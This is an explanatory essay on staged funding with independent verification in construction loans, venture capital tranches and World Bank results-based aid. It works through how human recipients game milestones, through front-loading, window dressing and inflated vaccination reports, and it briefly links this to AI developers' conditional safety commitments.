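# Staged release with independent verification, and what it suggests for conditional AI safety commitments

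## How staged release works in construction lending, venture capital and aid

Staged release means handing over money or access in parts, each only after the recipient has met a stated condition. Each part is called a tranche, and the condition for releasing it is called a release condition, or milestone. Construction lenders, venture capital investors and development banks all work this way because their projects run for years and nobody can judge them well at the outset. A funder releases the money, a recipient does the work, and a verifier reports whether the recipient has met the condition. One party can fill two of these roles. For example, some venture investors judge for themselves whether a company has earned its next payment.

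Some AI developers have made a similar promise, called an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a specified capability, the developer will either have specified safeguards in place or stop work. How much developers can learn from lenders, investors and donors depends on the details of how staged release works in those fields.

### Why funders pay in parts

Paying in stages addresses two problems. After paying, the funder cannot see how hard the recipient is working or whether the money has gone to another project. The funder also cannot know at the start whether the project is good, and the recipient, who often knows more, has a strong incentive to sound confident.

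*The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) reviews the economic theory of staged funding. A funder who has paid only part of the money can still stop, and that option is worth most when the project's prospects are most uncertain. The threat of stopping also makes the recipient work harder. A founder who believes in the company can signal that confidence by accepting staged money, since a strong company runs little risk of losing the next payment. Staging also protects the investor when the founder's skills are indispensable, because such a founder could take all the money and then refuse to work without better terms. Small early payments limit how much the investor has at risk, and by the time later ones fall due, the company has absorbed much of the founder's know-how.

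The option to stop saves a funder the later payments on projects that would fail. Suppose a project needs a payment *I*₁ now and *I*₂ later, and returns *V* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. A funder who pays everything at the start expects a profit of *pV* − *I*₁ − *I*₂. If a perfect verifier can tell after the first payment which projects will succeed, the funder makes the second payment only to those, and expects *p*(*V* − *I*₂) − *I*₁. The gain is (1 − *p*)*I*₂, the probability of failure times the second payment. With two payments of $5 million, a 40% chance of success and a return of $30 million, expected profit rises from $2 million to $5 million.

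Verifiers make mistakes. Let α be the share of bad projects that pass verification, and β the share of good projects that fail it and then end for lack of money. The gain from staging shrinks to (1 − *p*)(1 − α)*I*₂ − *p*β(*V* − *I*₂). If 30% of bad projects pass and 10% of good ones fail, the $3 million gain in the example drops to $1.1 million. Failing a good project forfeits $25 million, while passing a bad one wastes $5 million, so a funder with a promising project has a legitimate reason to be lenient about a near miss.

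Suppose the next tranche is worth *b* to the recipient, working hard costs *c*, and working hard raises the chance of passing verification from *q*₀ to *q*₁. The recipient works hard if (*q*₁ − *q*₀)*b* is greater than *c*. If the verifier passes everybody, *q*₀ and *q*₁ are equal, so no tranche, however large, gives the recipient a reason to work hard.

Staging also has drawbacks. Negotiating each payment takes time, which can delay a product. An investor who knows the company will run out of money without the next payment can use that to extract better terms, and a founder who expects this has less reason to put in the effort. Bienz and Hirsch also mention window dressing, in which founders manipulate information to secure further payments.

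### Construction lending: payment for work in place

A construction loan pays for the building that secures it, so until the building is finished, the bank's collateral is a plot of land with part of a structure on it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, points out a further difficulty in its March 2022 handbook for examiners, *Commercial Real Estate Lending*. Most construction loans require no repayment of principal during the work, so the bank can't rely on missed instalments to warn it of trouble, as it would with an ordinary loan. It has to check the progress of the work instead.

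The borrower puts its own money into the project before the bank advances any. It also gives the bank a detailed budget with a contingency, usually 5 to 10 percent of the total. The borrower generally takes its profit only after the building is complete and has tenants or buyers, because taking it earlier would leave less reason to finish. The builder draws up a schedule of values, which divides the contract price among items of work such as excavation, steel and roofing. Every later payment refers to this schedule.

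The builder asks for money about once a month. *Competent Draw Package Details*, an undated set of instructions for construction borrowers, describes the usual paperwork. The builder completes two standard American Institute of Architects forms. Form G703 lists how much of each item in the schedule of values is complete. Form G702 adds up these amounts, and the architect signs it to certify the work. The borrower adds its other costs, such as fees and interest, and sends the package to the lender as a draw request.

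The lender releases money for building work only after its own construction consultant has visited the site and written a report. The report typically covers whether the work follows the plans, what percentage is complete and whether the project is on schedule. The lender also checks that the loan is "in balance", meaning that the undrawn money and the borrower's own funds will together cover the cost of the remaining work.

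Lien waivers come next. Unpaid builders, subcontractors and suppliers can file a mechanic's lien, a legal claim on the property that in some places ranks ahead of the bank's. A bank could therefore pay the builder in full and still find its claim ranked behind that of a steel supplier the builder never paid. To prevent this, each subcontractor signs an unconditional waiver for the payment it has already received and a conditional one for the payment now due. A title company also searches for liens before the bank pays.

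Each payment equals (1 − *r*)*W* − *P*, where *W* is the value of all completed work, *r* is the share the lender holds back and *P* is the sum already paid. Suppose the lender holds back 10% on a $10 million contract. After three months, the builder has completed $3 million of work and received $2.7 million. By the end of the fourth month, completed work totals $4 million, so the builder receives $3.6 million minus $2.7 million, or $900,000, and the lender is holding $400,000.

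That reserve is called the retainage. According to the OCC, it is normally 10 to 20 percent of each payment and is meant to cover cost overruns and unpaid bills. It also gives the builder a reason to finish, because it grows as the work proceeds and is largest at the end, when the remaining jobs are small and tedious and the builder would like to move its crew to another site. On the $10 million contract, the builder still has $1 million to collect on the last day. Lenders sometimes relax the terms before then. The instructions in *Competent Draw Package Details* let the lender reduce the retainage once the building is half complete. They release the retainage after substantial completion, minus at least 150 percent of the value of any small unfinished items.

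For the final draw, the OCC wants the file to contain lien waivers from everyone who worked on the project, a final inspection report confirming that the building is complete and meets its specifications, and a certificate of occupancy from the local building authority, a public body with no stake in the loan.

Loans for houses and small commercial buildings often follow a simpler schedule, most commonly five equal instalments. The bank pays each of the first four when an inspection shows that the building has reached an agreed stage, and the fifth only after the legal period for filing liens has ended. The inspector checks whether the building has reached the stage and doesn't have to estimate what percentage of the work is complete.

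Several people with different employers therefore look at the building before the bank pays. The OCC also prefers that the bank staff who approve draws be separate from those who brought in the loan, and it lists approval by two people among the controls on each disbursement. The system works as well as it does because construction work is easy to inspect. Its weakness is the schedule of values, which the builder writes and can distort by overstating the cost of the early work, a practice called front loading.

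A project can pass every site inspection and still cause its lender serious losses, because inspections don't establish what the finished building will be worth. A draw request measures the cost of work in place, which is a poor guide to that value. Market conditions can change over the years a large project takes, and the OCC warns that even signed advance sales may fall through if values decline.

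### Venture capital: new rounds and tranches inside a round

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies, many of which have no revenue and little property to pledge. They stage their money in two ways. With round financing, the investor pays for a limited stretch of work, and the two sides negotiate a new price and terms when the company needs more. With milestone financing, one contract commits the whole sum and sets conditions for each tranche. Legally, an investor can decline to join a new round for any reason, but owes the next tranche of a milestone financing once the company has met the condition. *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates to the Model Legal Documents* (2025), by the law firm Foley & Lardner, gives a typical case in which the investor pays $5 million of a $10 million investment at the first closing and the other $5 million if and when the company reaches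 $10 million in annual recurring revenue.

The oldest large body of evidence concerns venture capital rounds. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors watched most closely in industries with few tangible assets, high research spending and high market values relative to book values. Rounds in those industries were closer together, so companies had to come back for money sooner. The theory of hidden effort and hidden quality predicts this, because a laboratory's progress is harder to see than a factory's, and its assets fetch less if the company closes. Tian (2011), in *The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing*, found that investors located farther from a company used more rounds, at shorter intervals and with less money in each. Investors seem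 to use staging as a substitute for visits they cannot easily make.

*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) examines the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. In 14.6% of these rounds, the investors paid only part of the committed money at closing and made the rest conditional. Among companies' first rounds, the figure was 20.4%. In the median round, investors committed $4.5 million and paid $3.6 million on signing. In two cases, the company received 5% of the committed money at the start.

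Under these contracts, investors paid the next part when the company met a concrete condition, such as completing new clinical tests, obtaining a patent, reaching its projected revenue, hiring a chief executive or winning its board's approval for a plan to enter new markets. Some contracts required only that the founder still work there. Actions like these governed the release of money in 8.9% of all rounds, financial results in 4.2% and other measures of performance in 3.3%, with some overlap. Investors therefore tied money most often to actions that a founder can control and anyone can check afterwards. For example, it is easy to verify that a company has hired a chief executive, and the payment does not depend on whether the hire improved the company.

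Kaplan and Strömberg's findings on the time between financing rounds only partly agree with Gompers's. Founders who had already built a successful company went longer between rounds, which fits the idea that investors are less cautious with founders they know more about. But none of Gompers's industry measures made a significant difference in their data, which they suggest may be because their sample was smaller. They also checked the commercial database Gompers used against their own 213 rounds and found significant errors for 95 of them. Random errors would tend to blur a pattern rather than create one, so Gompers's result probably holds, though the exact size of the effects is somewhat doubtful. Kaplan and Strömberg's data also have a weakness, because the contracts came from firms they had a relationship with and mostly predate the boom of 1999 and 2000.

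Bienz and Hirsch examined 464 German financing rounds in 290 companies between 1991 and 2004 and found some form of staging in 70% of them. Of the staged cases, 59% relied on separate rounds alone, 17% on milestones alone and 24% on both. Milestones therefore appeared in roughly 29% of all rounds, about twice the share in the American contracts, though the German sample leaned heavily towards start-ups. Bienz and Hirsch argue that milestones are only possible where the parties can predict how the work will develop. They also argue that milestones appeal most to founders who expect to be in a weak bargaining position later, because they fix the terms before the investor can exploit that weakness. The share of staged cases that relied on separate rounds alone fell from 86% before 1998 to 47% after 2000, when the market had turned against founders.

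Milestone contracts, unlike separate rounds, require someone to decide whether the company has met the condition. Alon Kapen, a lawyer at Farrell Fritz, discusses this problem in *Milestone Money* (2025). Suppose the milestone is $2 million of annual recurring revenue by a certain quarter. The parties might mean revenue under accounting rules, one good quarter multiplied by four, or cash in the bank. Investors like to keep the right to approve the result themselves, but founders resist because an investor could deny that they hit the target when they had. The alternatives are a certificate from the company's board or a decision by an outside party.

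The neutrality of a board certificate depends on who controls the board. In the contracts that Kaplan and Strömberg studied, investors held a majority of board seats in 25% of cases and founders in 14%. In the remaining 61%, neither side had a majority, so directors chosen by mutual agreement could cast the deciding votes.

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's American trade body, publishes model contracts that many deals start from. In October 2025 it added terms for investing in tranches, including optional wording in the model share purchase agreement for a second closing that depends on a milestone (NVCA, 2025). According to Kapen, the agreement favours certification by the board or a third party over the investor's own approval, and includes fallback terms for a missed milestone, such as partial funding, an extension and a window for renegotiation.

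A cycle under such an agreement runs roughly as follows. The parties define the milestone and the price of each tranche, and the investor pays the first. Between closings, the company reports on its budget and accepts limits on major transactions. When it believes it has reached the milestone, it obtains the certificate and repeats some of the legal assurances it gave at the start. The investor then pays the second tranche. If the company must repeat every assurance, an investor who no longer wants the deal can look for a small inaccuracy and refuse to pay, even though the company has met its milestone. Kapen suggests repeating only the fundamental assurances, such as those about ownership of the shares and the intellectual property.

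Tranches are still most common in medicine, where clinical trials supply natural milestones. Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026) found that 31.7% of life-science financings had tranches in the third quarter of 2026, up from 28% in the second. The figures cover only the law firm's own deals, so the rise is from 7 of 25 deals to 13 of 41.

### Aid: the World Bank's Program-for-Results

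The World Bank lends to the governments of developing countries, and for most of its history it has reimbursed them for spending they could document with receipts. *The Anatomy of Program-for-Results* (Gelb and Hashmi, 2014) describes the two instruments the Bank had before 2012. Investment loans, about 80 percent of its lending, covered spending on agreed inputs such as building materials. Policy loans paid out when a government carried out agreed reforms. Neither suited the routine work of running schools and clinics or repairing roads, so in January 2012 the Bank approved a third instrument, Program-for-Results, for that work.

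Under Program-for-Results, the Bank supports a programme that the government owns and partly funds. The two sides agree on disbursement-linked indicators, each with a sum attached. A verification protocol specifies each indicator's exact definition, its data source and the body that will check the figures, which may be a government audit office or an outside firm. The government runs the programme through its own ministries and budget. It reports its results, the verifier checks them, and the Bank pays.

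Governments need money before they have results, so the Bank can pay an advance and later deduct it from what the government earns. It can also pay in proportion to progress. Suppose the Bank offers $20 million for enrolling 200,000 more children, and the verifier confirms 150,000. If the indicator is scalable, the government earns $15 million, and if it has already received a $5 million advance, the Bank now pays the remaining $10 million. If the indicator is all-or-nothing, the government earns nothing until it reaches the full number. A small counting error changes a proportional payment only slightly, but under an all-or-nothing target it can decide whether a government close to the target earns the full $20 million.

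Indicators of "results" can reward a process or action, such as adopting a new procedure, an output, such as the number of children enrolled, or an outcome, such as what those children learn. Gelb and Hashmi add indicators for the performance of the system that delivers the service, which the Bank included because it wanted improvements to last after its money stopped. They question how far anyone can measure a system's performance objectively apart from its outputs. They found that in the first four operations, in Nepal, Uruguay, Morocco and Tanzania, the Bank had mostly tied money for system reform to actions and made only modest use of measures of system performance. Some of these operations came close to paying for outputs alone, while others overlapped with the old policy loans.

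Governments, like founders, prefer conditions based on actions because they can control what they do. A ministry can issue a manual, but it cannot guarantee that children learn to read. If payment depends on learning, the government carries the risk of a drought, a strike or a badly run test. Tying payment to the manual shifts the risk to the donor, who may pay for a manual that nobody opens.

Gelb and Hashmi compare the World Bank's Program-for-Results with Cash on Delivery aid, which Nancy Birdsall and William Savedoff proposed in 2009. Under Cash on Delivery, the donor and the government choose very few indicators, define a baseline, agree on what each gain is worth and arrange independent monitoring. The donor then leaves the method to the government. One attraction is protection against theft. If the donor pays no more than the results cost, stolen money can't produce the result, so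 the next payment never comes. The World Bank did not fully accept this argument. It excluded single purchases above $50 million from Program-for-Results and kept its right to investigate fraud. It also excluded projects that risk serious and irreversible harm to people or the environment, because payment by results doesn't protect against such harm. A government paid for each mile of repaired road receives the same amount even if the road opens a forest to loggers.

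In an early evaluation, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group reported that the Bank had approved 39 operations by 31 March 2016, with $9.4 billion of its own money supporting government programmes worth $49.9 billion. These operations compared well with the Bank's other lending on preparation, design and the government's sense of ownership. They cost about the same to prepare but significantly more to supervise.

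The evaluators were less satisfied with the results the Bank was paying for. Few operations had outcome-level objectives, and most aimed at institutional changes, outputs or early outcomes. Some indicators did not fully cover the stated objective. The evaluators urged the Bank to tie payments to the activities that matter most for the outcome rather than to routine, repetitive actions. They also saw supervision shift towards the indicators tied to payment, at the expense of the rest of the programme. These findings concern design. None of the 39 operations had closed, so the evaluators could not judge whether paying for results had produced better schools or clinics than ordinary lending would have.

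Gelb and Hashmi raise a puzzle for any such judgement. If a government misses its targets and the Bank withholds the money, the contract has worked as intended, but the children are no better off. By a lending institution's usual measures, that outcome would count as a failure.

### Who pays for a wrong verdict

A verifier can be too lenient or too strict, and different people bear the loss in each field. A construction lender that pays for work the builder has not done may have to foreclose on a half-finished building and sell it for less than the debt. The borrower's equity, the retainage or an insurer that has guaranteed completion absorbs some of that loss first. A venture investor can recover much less, since a failed software company leaves little to sell. In both fields, a verifier who is too lenient puts the funder's own money at risk, which gives the funder a reason to check.

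Program-for-Results differs on this point because, where the Bank's money is a loan, the government must repay it whether or not the results were real. A false report of success therefore costs the Bank little money, but it leaves the country's taxpayers with a debt for services they never received.

An unjust refusal to release money, by contrast, hurts the recipient in all three fields. Builders wait to be reimbursed for wages they have already paid, a company may run out of cash when its product is nearly ready, and a ministry has to find other money for work it has already done.

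| | Construction lending | Venture capital tranches | Program-for-Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the funder releases | Part of a loan, usually monthly, minus retainage | The next part of a committed investment | Part of a loan or grant to a government |
| What the condition measures | Value of work in place, or a finished stage of building | An action, a technical result or a financial target | An action, an output, an outcome or the performance of a system |
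| Who verifies | Architect, lender's consultant, title company and, at the end, the building authority | The investor, the company's board or a third party | The body that the verification protocol names, such as an audit office or outside firm |
| Who loses if the verifier wrongly passes the recipient | The lender, after the borrower's equity, retainage and any completion guarantee | The investor | Taxpayers of the borrowing country, and citizens who do not get the service |
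| Who loses if the verifier wrongly fails the recipient | Builder and subcontractors, then the borrower through delay | Founders and staff, and the investor if a good company closes | The government, which has already spent the money |

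## Milestone gaming

Milestone gaming means meeting the letter of a release condition, or appearing to meet it, without making the progress the condition is meant to measure. Because recipients know in advance what the verifier will look at, a verifier can pass a bad project without making a mistake.

A recipient has a reason to game a milestone when gaming costs less than doing the work. Suppose a recipient is waiting for a $5 million tranche. Working hard costs $2 million and gives an 80% chance of passing verification, while doing little costs nothing and gives a 30% chance. The expected return after costs is $2 million from working hard and $1.5 million from doing little, so the recipient works. Now suppose that spending $200,000 on the appearance of progress raises the chance of passing with little work from 30% to 60%. The expected return from gaming is then $2.8 million, more than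 from either alternative, and the funder will probably pay for a project on which little work was done.

### Four kinds of gaming

Recipients game milestones in four main ways. They can report something that did not happen. They can arrange the contract so that early milestones pay more than the early work costs. They can push up a number without improving the thing it measures. Or they can do the measured work properly and neglect everything else the funder wanted.

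Gaming lies between honest optimism and fraud. Optimists believe what they tell the funder and would have acted the same way without a milestone. Fraudsters knowingly make false statements or take money for work they never mean to do. False reporting is the hardest kind of gaming to classify. It is fraud when someone submits a figure for payment knowing it is false, but a false total can also come from tired clerks, double counting and officials who don't question a welcome number. In the other kinds of gaming, everything the recipient tells the verifier can be true.

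| Kind of gaming | Example | Honest optimism | Plain fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reporting | A ministry passes on inflated clinic counts without checking them | A ministry relies on an old census and overestimates the share of children its clinics reach | An official invents vaccinations to collect the payment |
| Shifting value to early milestones | A builder prices the early work above its cost | A builder expects the ground to be harder to dig than it is | A builder bills for foundations that nobody has poured |
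| Improving the measure alone | A founder offers discounts to pull next quarter's sales into this one | A founder expects this quarter's new customers to stay | A founder books sales to customers who do not exist |
| Neglecting what nobody measures | A ministry resurfaces its roads and lets the drains block | A ministry believes the drains will last another year | An official pockets the money meant for the drains |

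A funder can often refuse payment without establishing the recipient's intent, since it only has to show that the recipient did not meet the condition. Intent matters more when the funder decides whether to work with the recipient again or seek legal advice.

### Front-loading a construction contract

A construction lender bases its payments on a schedule of values that the builder writes, so the builder can put too much of the price on the early items. In a simplified example, the builder has a $1,000,000 contract and makes no profit. The builder prices the foundations, which cost $200,000, at $300,000; the structure at its cost of $400,000; and the finishing work, which also costs $400,000, at $300,000. The lender holds back 10% of each payment as retainage.

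| Stage completed | Builder has spent | Builder has received | Lender still holds | Cost of the remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | $200,000 | $270,000 | $730,000 | $800,000 |
| Structure | $600,000 | $630,000 | $370,000 | $400,000 |
| Finishing | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

After the foundations, the builder is $70,000 ahead, and the lender holds $70,000 less than the rest of the building will cost. With honest prices, the builder would have received $180,000, and the lender would hold $820,000 for $800,000 of remaining work. If the builder then goes bankrupt, the lender has $730,000 to hire another builder for that $800,000 of work, and builders who take over a half-finished site rarely charge less than the first.

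Front-loading also weakens the builder's reason to finish. Once the structure is up, the builder must spend another $400,000 to collect the last $370,000, including retainage. Leaving the site saves $30,000, not counting the cost of any lawsuit or damage to the builder's reputation. Under honest prices, the builder would still have $460,000 to collect for the same work.

The lender's cushion after the first item is *C* − (1 − *r*)*P*, where *C* is the item's cost, *P* is its price in the schedule and *r* is the retainage rate. At a 10% rate, the cushion disappears once the builder overprices the item by about 11%, which here means pricing the foundations above $222,000. Even at a 20% rate, the lender would hold $760,000 and still be $40,000 short. It would have to hold back a third of the payment to offset the overpricing.

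Routine checks can miss all of this. The site inspector correctly reports that the foundations are complete. The lender then tests whether the loan is in balance. If the lender takes the cost of the remaining work from the builder's schedule, it finds $700,000 of unfinished items against $730,000 in hand, so the loan appears to have $30,000 to spare.

Builders have an innocent reason to want money early, since they pay wages and deposits before the first draw arrives. A builder can ask openly for an advance, and the lender can decide what security to require. A front-loaded schedule gives the builder the same advance without the lender's knowledge.

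The method works wherever the recipient helps set the payment for each milestone. A ministry negotiating disbursement-linked indicators, the measures that trigger aid payments, could ask for large sums for adopting a plan in the first year and small ones for better schools in the fifth. It would then collect most of the money before the difficult work of improving schools began.

### Window dressing in venture capital

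Founders can improve a company's figures without improving the company. *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement* (Laux, 2026) gives these examples: steep discounts that bring sales forward, promotions that inflate user activity, and new definitions that make a metric look better. The sales and users are real, but they are weaker evidence of the company's future than they seem to the investor.

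Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, showed that staging itself tempts founders to inflate short-term results, and that the form of the investment can remove the temptation. In their model, an investor finances a project in stages and can abandon it after seeing its short-term performance, which the founder can bias upwards. If the investor holds an ordinary mixture of debt and shares, better-looking results make abandonment less likely, and the founder gives up nothing in return. In an earlier version of the paper, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt*, Cornelli and Yosha (1997) concluded that a founder with such a contract will always manipulate the results.

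A convertible security begins as a loan that the investor may later exchange for a fixed share of the company. Investors convert when the company looks valuable, so flattering results also make conversion more likely. Suppose the investor has lent $5 million, convertible into 60% of the shares, and the founder expects the company to be worth $20 million. The founder ends up with $15 million if the investor doesn't convert, but only $8 million if the investor converts and gets $12 million.

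Suppose window dressing would cut the chance of abandonment from 20% to 10% and raise the chance of conversion from 30% to 60%. The founder would gain 10% of $15 million, or $1.5 million, from the lower risk of abandonment, but lose 30% of $7 million, or $2.1 million, from the higher risk of conversion, and so does better to leave the results alone. With a plain loan, the same manipulation would gain the founder $1.5 million with no offsetting loss. Cornelli and Yosha show that appropriately designed conversion terms make the founder's loss outweigh the gain.

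This deterrent seems not to work on founders who privately expect a poor outcome, because they have no reason to fear conversion. If the company will be worth only $6 million, an investor who converts gets $3.6 million instead of $5 million, and the founder gets $2.4 million instead of $1 million. The security deters founders who believe in their companies and want to make a slow quarter look better than it was.

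Laux comes to nearly the opposite conclusion about manipulation. In this model, founders who are short of money can sometimes raise capital only under contracts that lead them to manipulate. In the main version, an investor keeps the founder after a good interim result and replaces the founder after a bad one. A founder who works hard turns out to be a suitable manager with probability *a*. Suitable founders always produce a good result, while unsuitable ones do so with probability *m*, the amount of manipulation. Manipulating costs the founder ½*km*², so results are harder to distort when *k* is high. Staying in charge is worth *B* to the founder, and a replaced founder receives an exit payment *Y*.

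The founder manipulates until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. The extra cost is *km*. The extra benefit is (1 − *a*)(*B* − *Y*), which is the chance of being unsuitable multiplied by what the founder would lose by leaving. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = (1 − *a*)(*B* − *Y*)/*k*.

If the exit payment equals the value of staying, *m* is zero, so the founder has no reason to hide bad news.

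But the exit payment uses up income that the founder could otherwise promise to investors. In Laux's numerical example, *a* is 0.6, *B* is 2 and *k* is 1.6. A project that needs up to 4.32 units of capital can afford the full exit payment of 2. One that needs 4.78 can afford only 1.39, and the formula then gives an *m* of about 0.15, so roughly 15% of unsuitable founders keep their jobs. If a project needs more than 5.01, no contract attracts investors. The parties can't fix the problem by agreeing on a larger exit payment later, because the investor would lose money and the founder has nothing to offer as compensation.

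Laux then applies the same mathematics to staged financing. A bad project replaces the unsuitable founder, and a refusal to fund the next stage replaces dismissal, so *m* is now the share of bad projects that pass verification. Manipulation is worst in companies with large financing gaps, where the option to stop would be most valuable. A larger second payment makes it worse, because the founder has to promise investors more and can keep less as compensation for failure. Laux also expects more manipulation in fields such as biotechnology and artificial intelligence, because outsiders find their performance measures hard to evaluate.

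The two models give different results for convertible securities because the founder chooses how hard to work only in Laux's model. Conversion takes money from founders whose results look good, and Laux's founders work because they hope to earn that money. An investor therefore has more reason to use a convertible when the main concern is distorted accounts. If the investor worries more that founders won't work hard, there is more reason to pay them for accepting failure.

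Both papers are theoretical, and Laux assumes that a good project never produces a bad interim result. Laux acknowledges that if good founders sometimes had bad results, manipulation could protect them from unjust dismissal. As evidence, Laux cites other researchers' finding that venture investors closed more start-ups after cloud computing made them cheaper to launch. This fits the model, in which cheaper companies can afford better terms for failure and so report their results more honestly. It also fits the simpler explanation that investors took more risks once each investment cost less. Laux proposes a sharper test of whether early performance figures became better predictors of later success in the sectors where costs fell.

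### False reporting in vaccination aid

Researchers have compared reported progress with an outside measure in aid for childhood vaccination. From 2000, Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines in poor countries, offered governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having received a third dose of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine (DTP3). The figures came from the governments' own health records. Clinic staff reported to district offices, which passed the totals to the health ministry.

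*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein, Charrow and colleagues, 2008) compared official vaccination figures with household surveys, which collect information directly from families. It estimated coverage in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006 and found that the gap between official and survey figures was significantly wider when a country was in Gavi's scheme, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and worldwide changes over time. In the 51 countries that received payments, governments had reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, while the surveys implied 7.4 million (uncertainty range 5.7 to 9.2 million). At $20 a child, Gavi should have paid about $150 million, but it had paid $290 million.

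According to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), six countries overstated their increase in coverage about fourfold, ten by more than twofold and 23 by less than that. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was close to 100% while surveys put it nearer 50%. Eight countries reported a smaller increase than the surveys showed and so gave up money they could have claimed, which suggests that poor record-keeping must explain some of the errors.

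Lim told the university that the researchers did not know exactly why the figures diverged, but mentioned incomplete records in health centres and pressure on staff to meet supervisors' targets. *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2014), from the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, lists other ways that figures can be wrong without dishonesty. A clinic may count doses it sent out instead of doses it gave, or vaccinate the same child twice. A district may divide by an outdated estimate of its child population. Surveys can err in the other direction, because mothers who have lost a vaccination card may not remember all three doses. A commentary from the same institute objected that the surveys differed from each other in many ways, and that Lim and colleagues had examined only one possible cause of the gap, whether the country had an agreement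 with Gavi.

Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, partly answered that objection by comparing two vaccines. Gavi paid for DTP3 but not for measles vaccination, although official figures for both come from the same kind of administrative records. If weak administration alone explained the growing gap between official figures and surveys, the gap should have grown for both vaccines. The exaggeration of DTP3 coverage grew after the payments began, while the exaggeration of measles coverage stayed the same. The effect was smaller than the most striking cases suggest. In the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, the researchers estimated that coverage was overstated by about 5% across 41 African countries. According to the 2014 report on African data, which draws on their work, Gavi's payments may not explain even most of the discrepancies.

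Dolan and MacNeil (2017), in *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage*, found no sign in later data that official figures exaggerated DTP3 coverage more than coverage of other vaccines. They matched 71 surveys with official figures for children born between about 2009 and 2013. Official DTP3 coverage was higher than survey coverage by a median of 27 percentage points, and the gaps for the other vaccines were between 26 and 30 points. The pattern was the same in countries eligible for Gavi's support. This contradicts Sandefur and Glassman less directly than it first appears to, because Gavi had suspended the old payments in 2008, and Dolan and MacNeil compared gaps in the later years, not how they changed when the payments began. They also counted only vaccinations confirmed by a card, which lowers survey coverage for every vaccine.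 Together, the two studies suggest that the payments added a modest exaggeration to records that were already unreliable.

Sandefur and Glassman distinguish between governments that misreport to donors and governments whose own front-line staff mislead them. Their example of the second is primary schooling. When African governments abolished school fees, many began to pay schools a grant per pupil, which gave head teachers a reason to report more pupils. Official enrolment exceeded survey estimates by 2.4 percentage points before the change, and the gap grew by roughly 10 points afterwards. A minister who passes on such a figure may believe it, so even skilful questioning of the minister won't reveal the error.

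Gavi defended its original choice of data when it replied to Lim and colleagues. It said that managing by performance requires timely figures, and that its board had wanted to strengthen governments' own systems instead of building parallel ones. Gavi also pointed out that the researchers had not found any misuse of the money. Even so, it suspended further payments while a group of experts examined the evidence.

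Gavi later tightened its rules. *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (McQueston and Fan, 2014) describes guidelines that required countries to get an independent assessment of their administrative data and to conduct two household surveys every five years. A country whose estimates differed by more than 5% had to explain the difference and present a plan to improve its monitoring. The previous year's rules had only encouraged countries with discrepancies to invest in better data. McQueston and Fan welcomed the change but doubted that checks alone would make the underlying records more accurate.

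The broader record partly supports that doubt. The World Health Organization and UNICEF review the coverage figures that governments report and correct those they find unreliable. In 1999, their average correction for low-income countries was less than one percentage point. By 2017, they were cutting these countries' figures by an average of six points, according to the Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism*. The Center's researchers could not explain the trend, and they note that the reviewers may have become stricter. But the official figures clearly did not become trustworthy after Gavi stopped paying countries $20 a child based on them.

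### Neglecting what nobody measures

A recipient can disappoint the funder even while reporting honestly, pricing every item fairly and not manipulating the figures. Holmström and Milgrom explained how in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), an economic theory paper in which they call the person who does the work the "agent" and the person who pays the "principal".

The argument needs five premises:

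1. The agent has several tasks, or one task with several sides to it.
2. Time and attention are limited, so more effort on one task makes effort on the others more costly.
3. The principal can measure some tasks well and others badly or not at all.
4. Rewards for performance depend on what the principal can measure.
5. The agent would do some work on every task without such rewards, out of habit, pride or a sense of duty.

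A stronger reward for a measured task therefore draws effort away from unmeasured ones. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the principal does better by weakening the reward, and in some cases by paying a flat sum regardless of measured results.

In a simple version with two tasks, the agent finds an hour of work equally burdensome on either task. The principal pays *s*₁ for each hour's worth of results on the first task and *s*₂ on the second. If both rates are zero, the agent has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the principal asks. If the principal can't measure the second task, *s*₂ has to be zero, and the agent will spend all its hours on the first task if *s*₁ is even slightly positive.

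Holmström and Milgrom's example was the American debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. A teacher on such a contract can drill the class in whatever the test covers and neglect what it leaves out, such as curiosity and clear writing. Gelb and Hashmi consider a similar case in aid, where a donor pays for repaired roads in a country with a corrupt and inefficient contracting system. If nobody reforms the system, the new surface soon crumbles, and the donor has to decide whether to pay for the same repairs again. The World Bank's evaluators found a similar problem among the funder's own staff, whose supervision of results-based loans shifted towards the indicators that triggered payment.

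A crude measure can be better than none, because an agent may do very little without one. Suppose clinic staff on flat salaries work 30 hours a week, split equally between vaccinating children and treating sick ones. If the funder pays per vaccination, they work 40 hours and spend all of them vaccinating. Count an hour of vaccination as worth 1 and an hour of treatment as worth *v*. Flat pay produces 15 + 15*v* and payment per vaccination produces 40, so flat pay is better only if *v* is above about 1.7. But if staff on flat pay work only 10 hours, flat pay produces 5 + 5*v* and is better only if *v* is above 7. Objections to crude targets are therefore strongest where people already work hard without them.

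The second premise can also fail, because measured and unmeasured work sometimes support each other. A clinic that keeps a better register to get paid can also use it to find children who have missed a dose. *Performance Based Reward for Immunization* examined nine countries in Gavi's scheme that had two consecutive data audits between 2002 and 2005. The quality of both reporting and the immunisation system had improved by the second audit. The study compared the same countries at two dates, so other changes could account for some of the improvement. Still, it found no sign that the reward had damaged the wider system.

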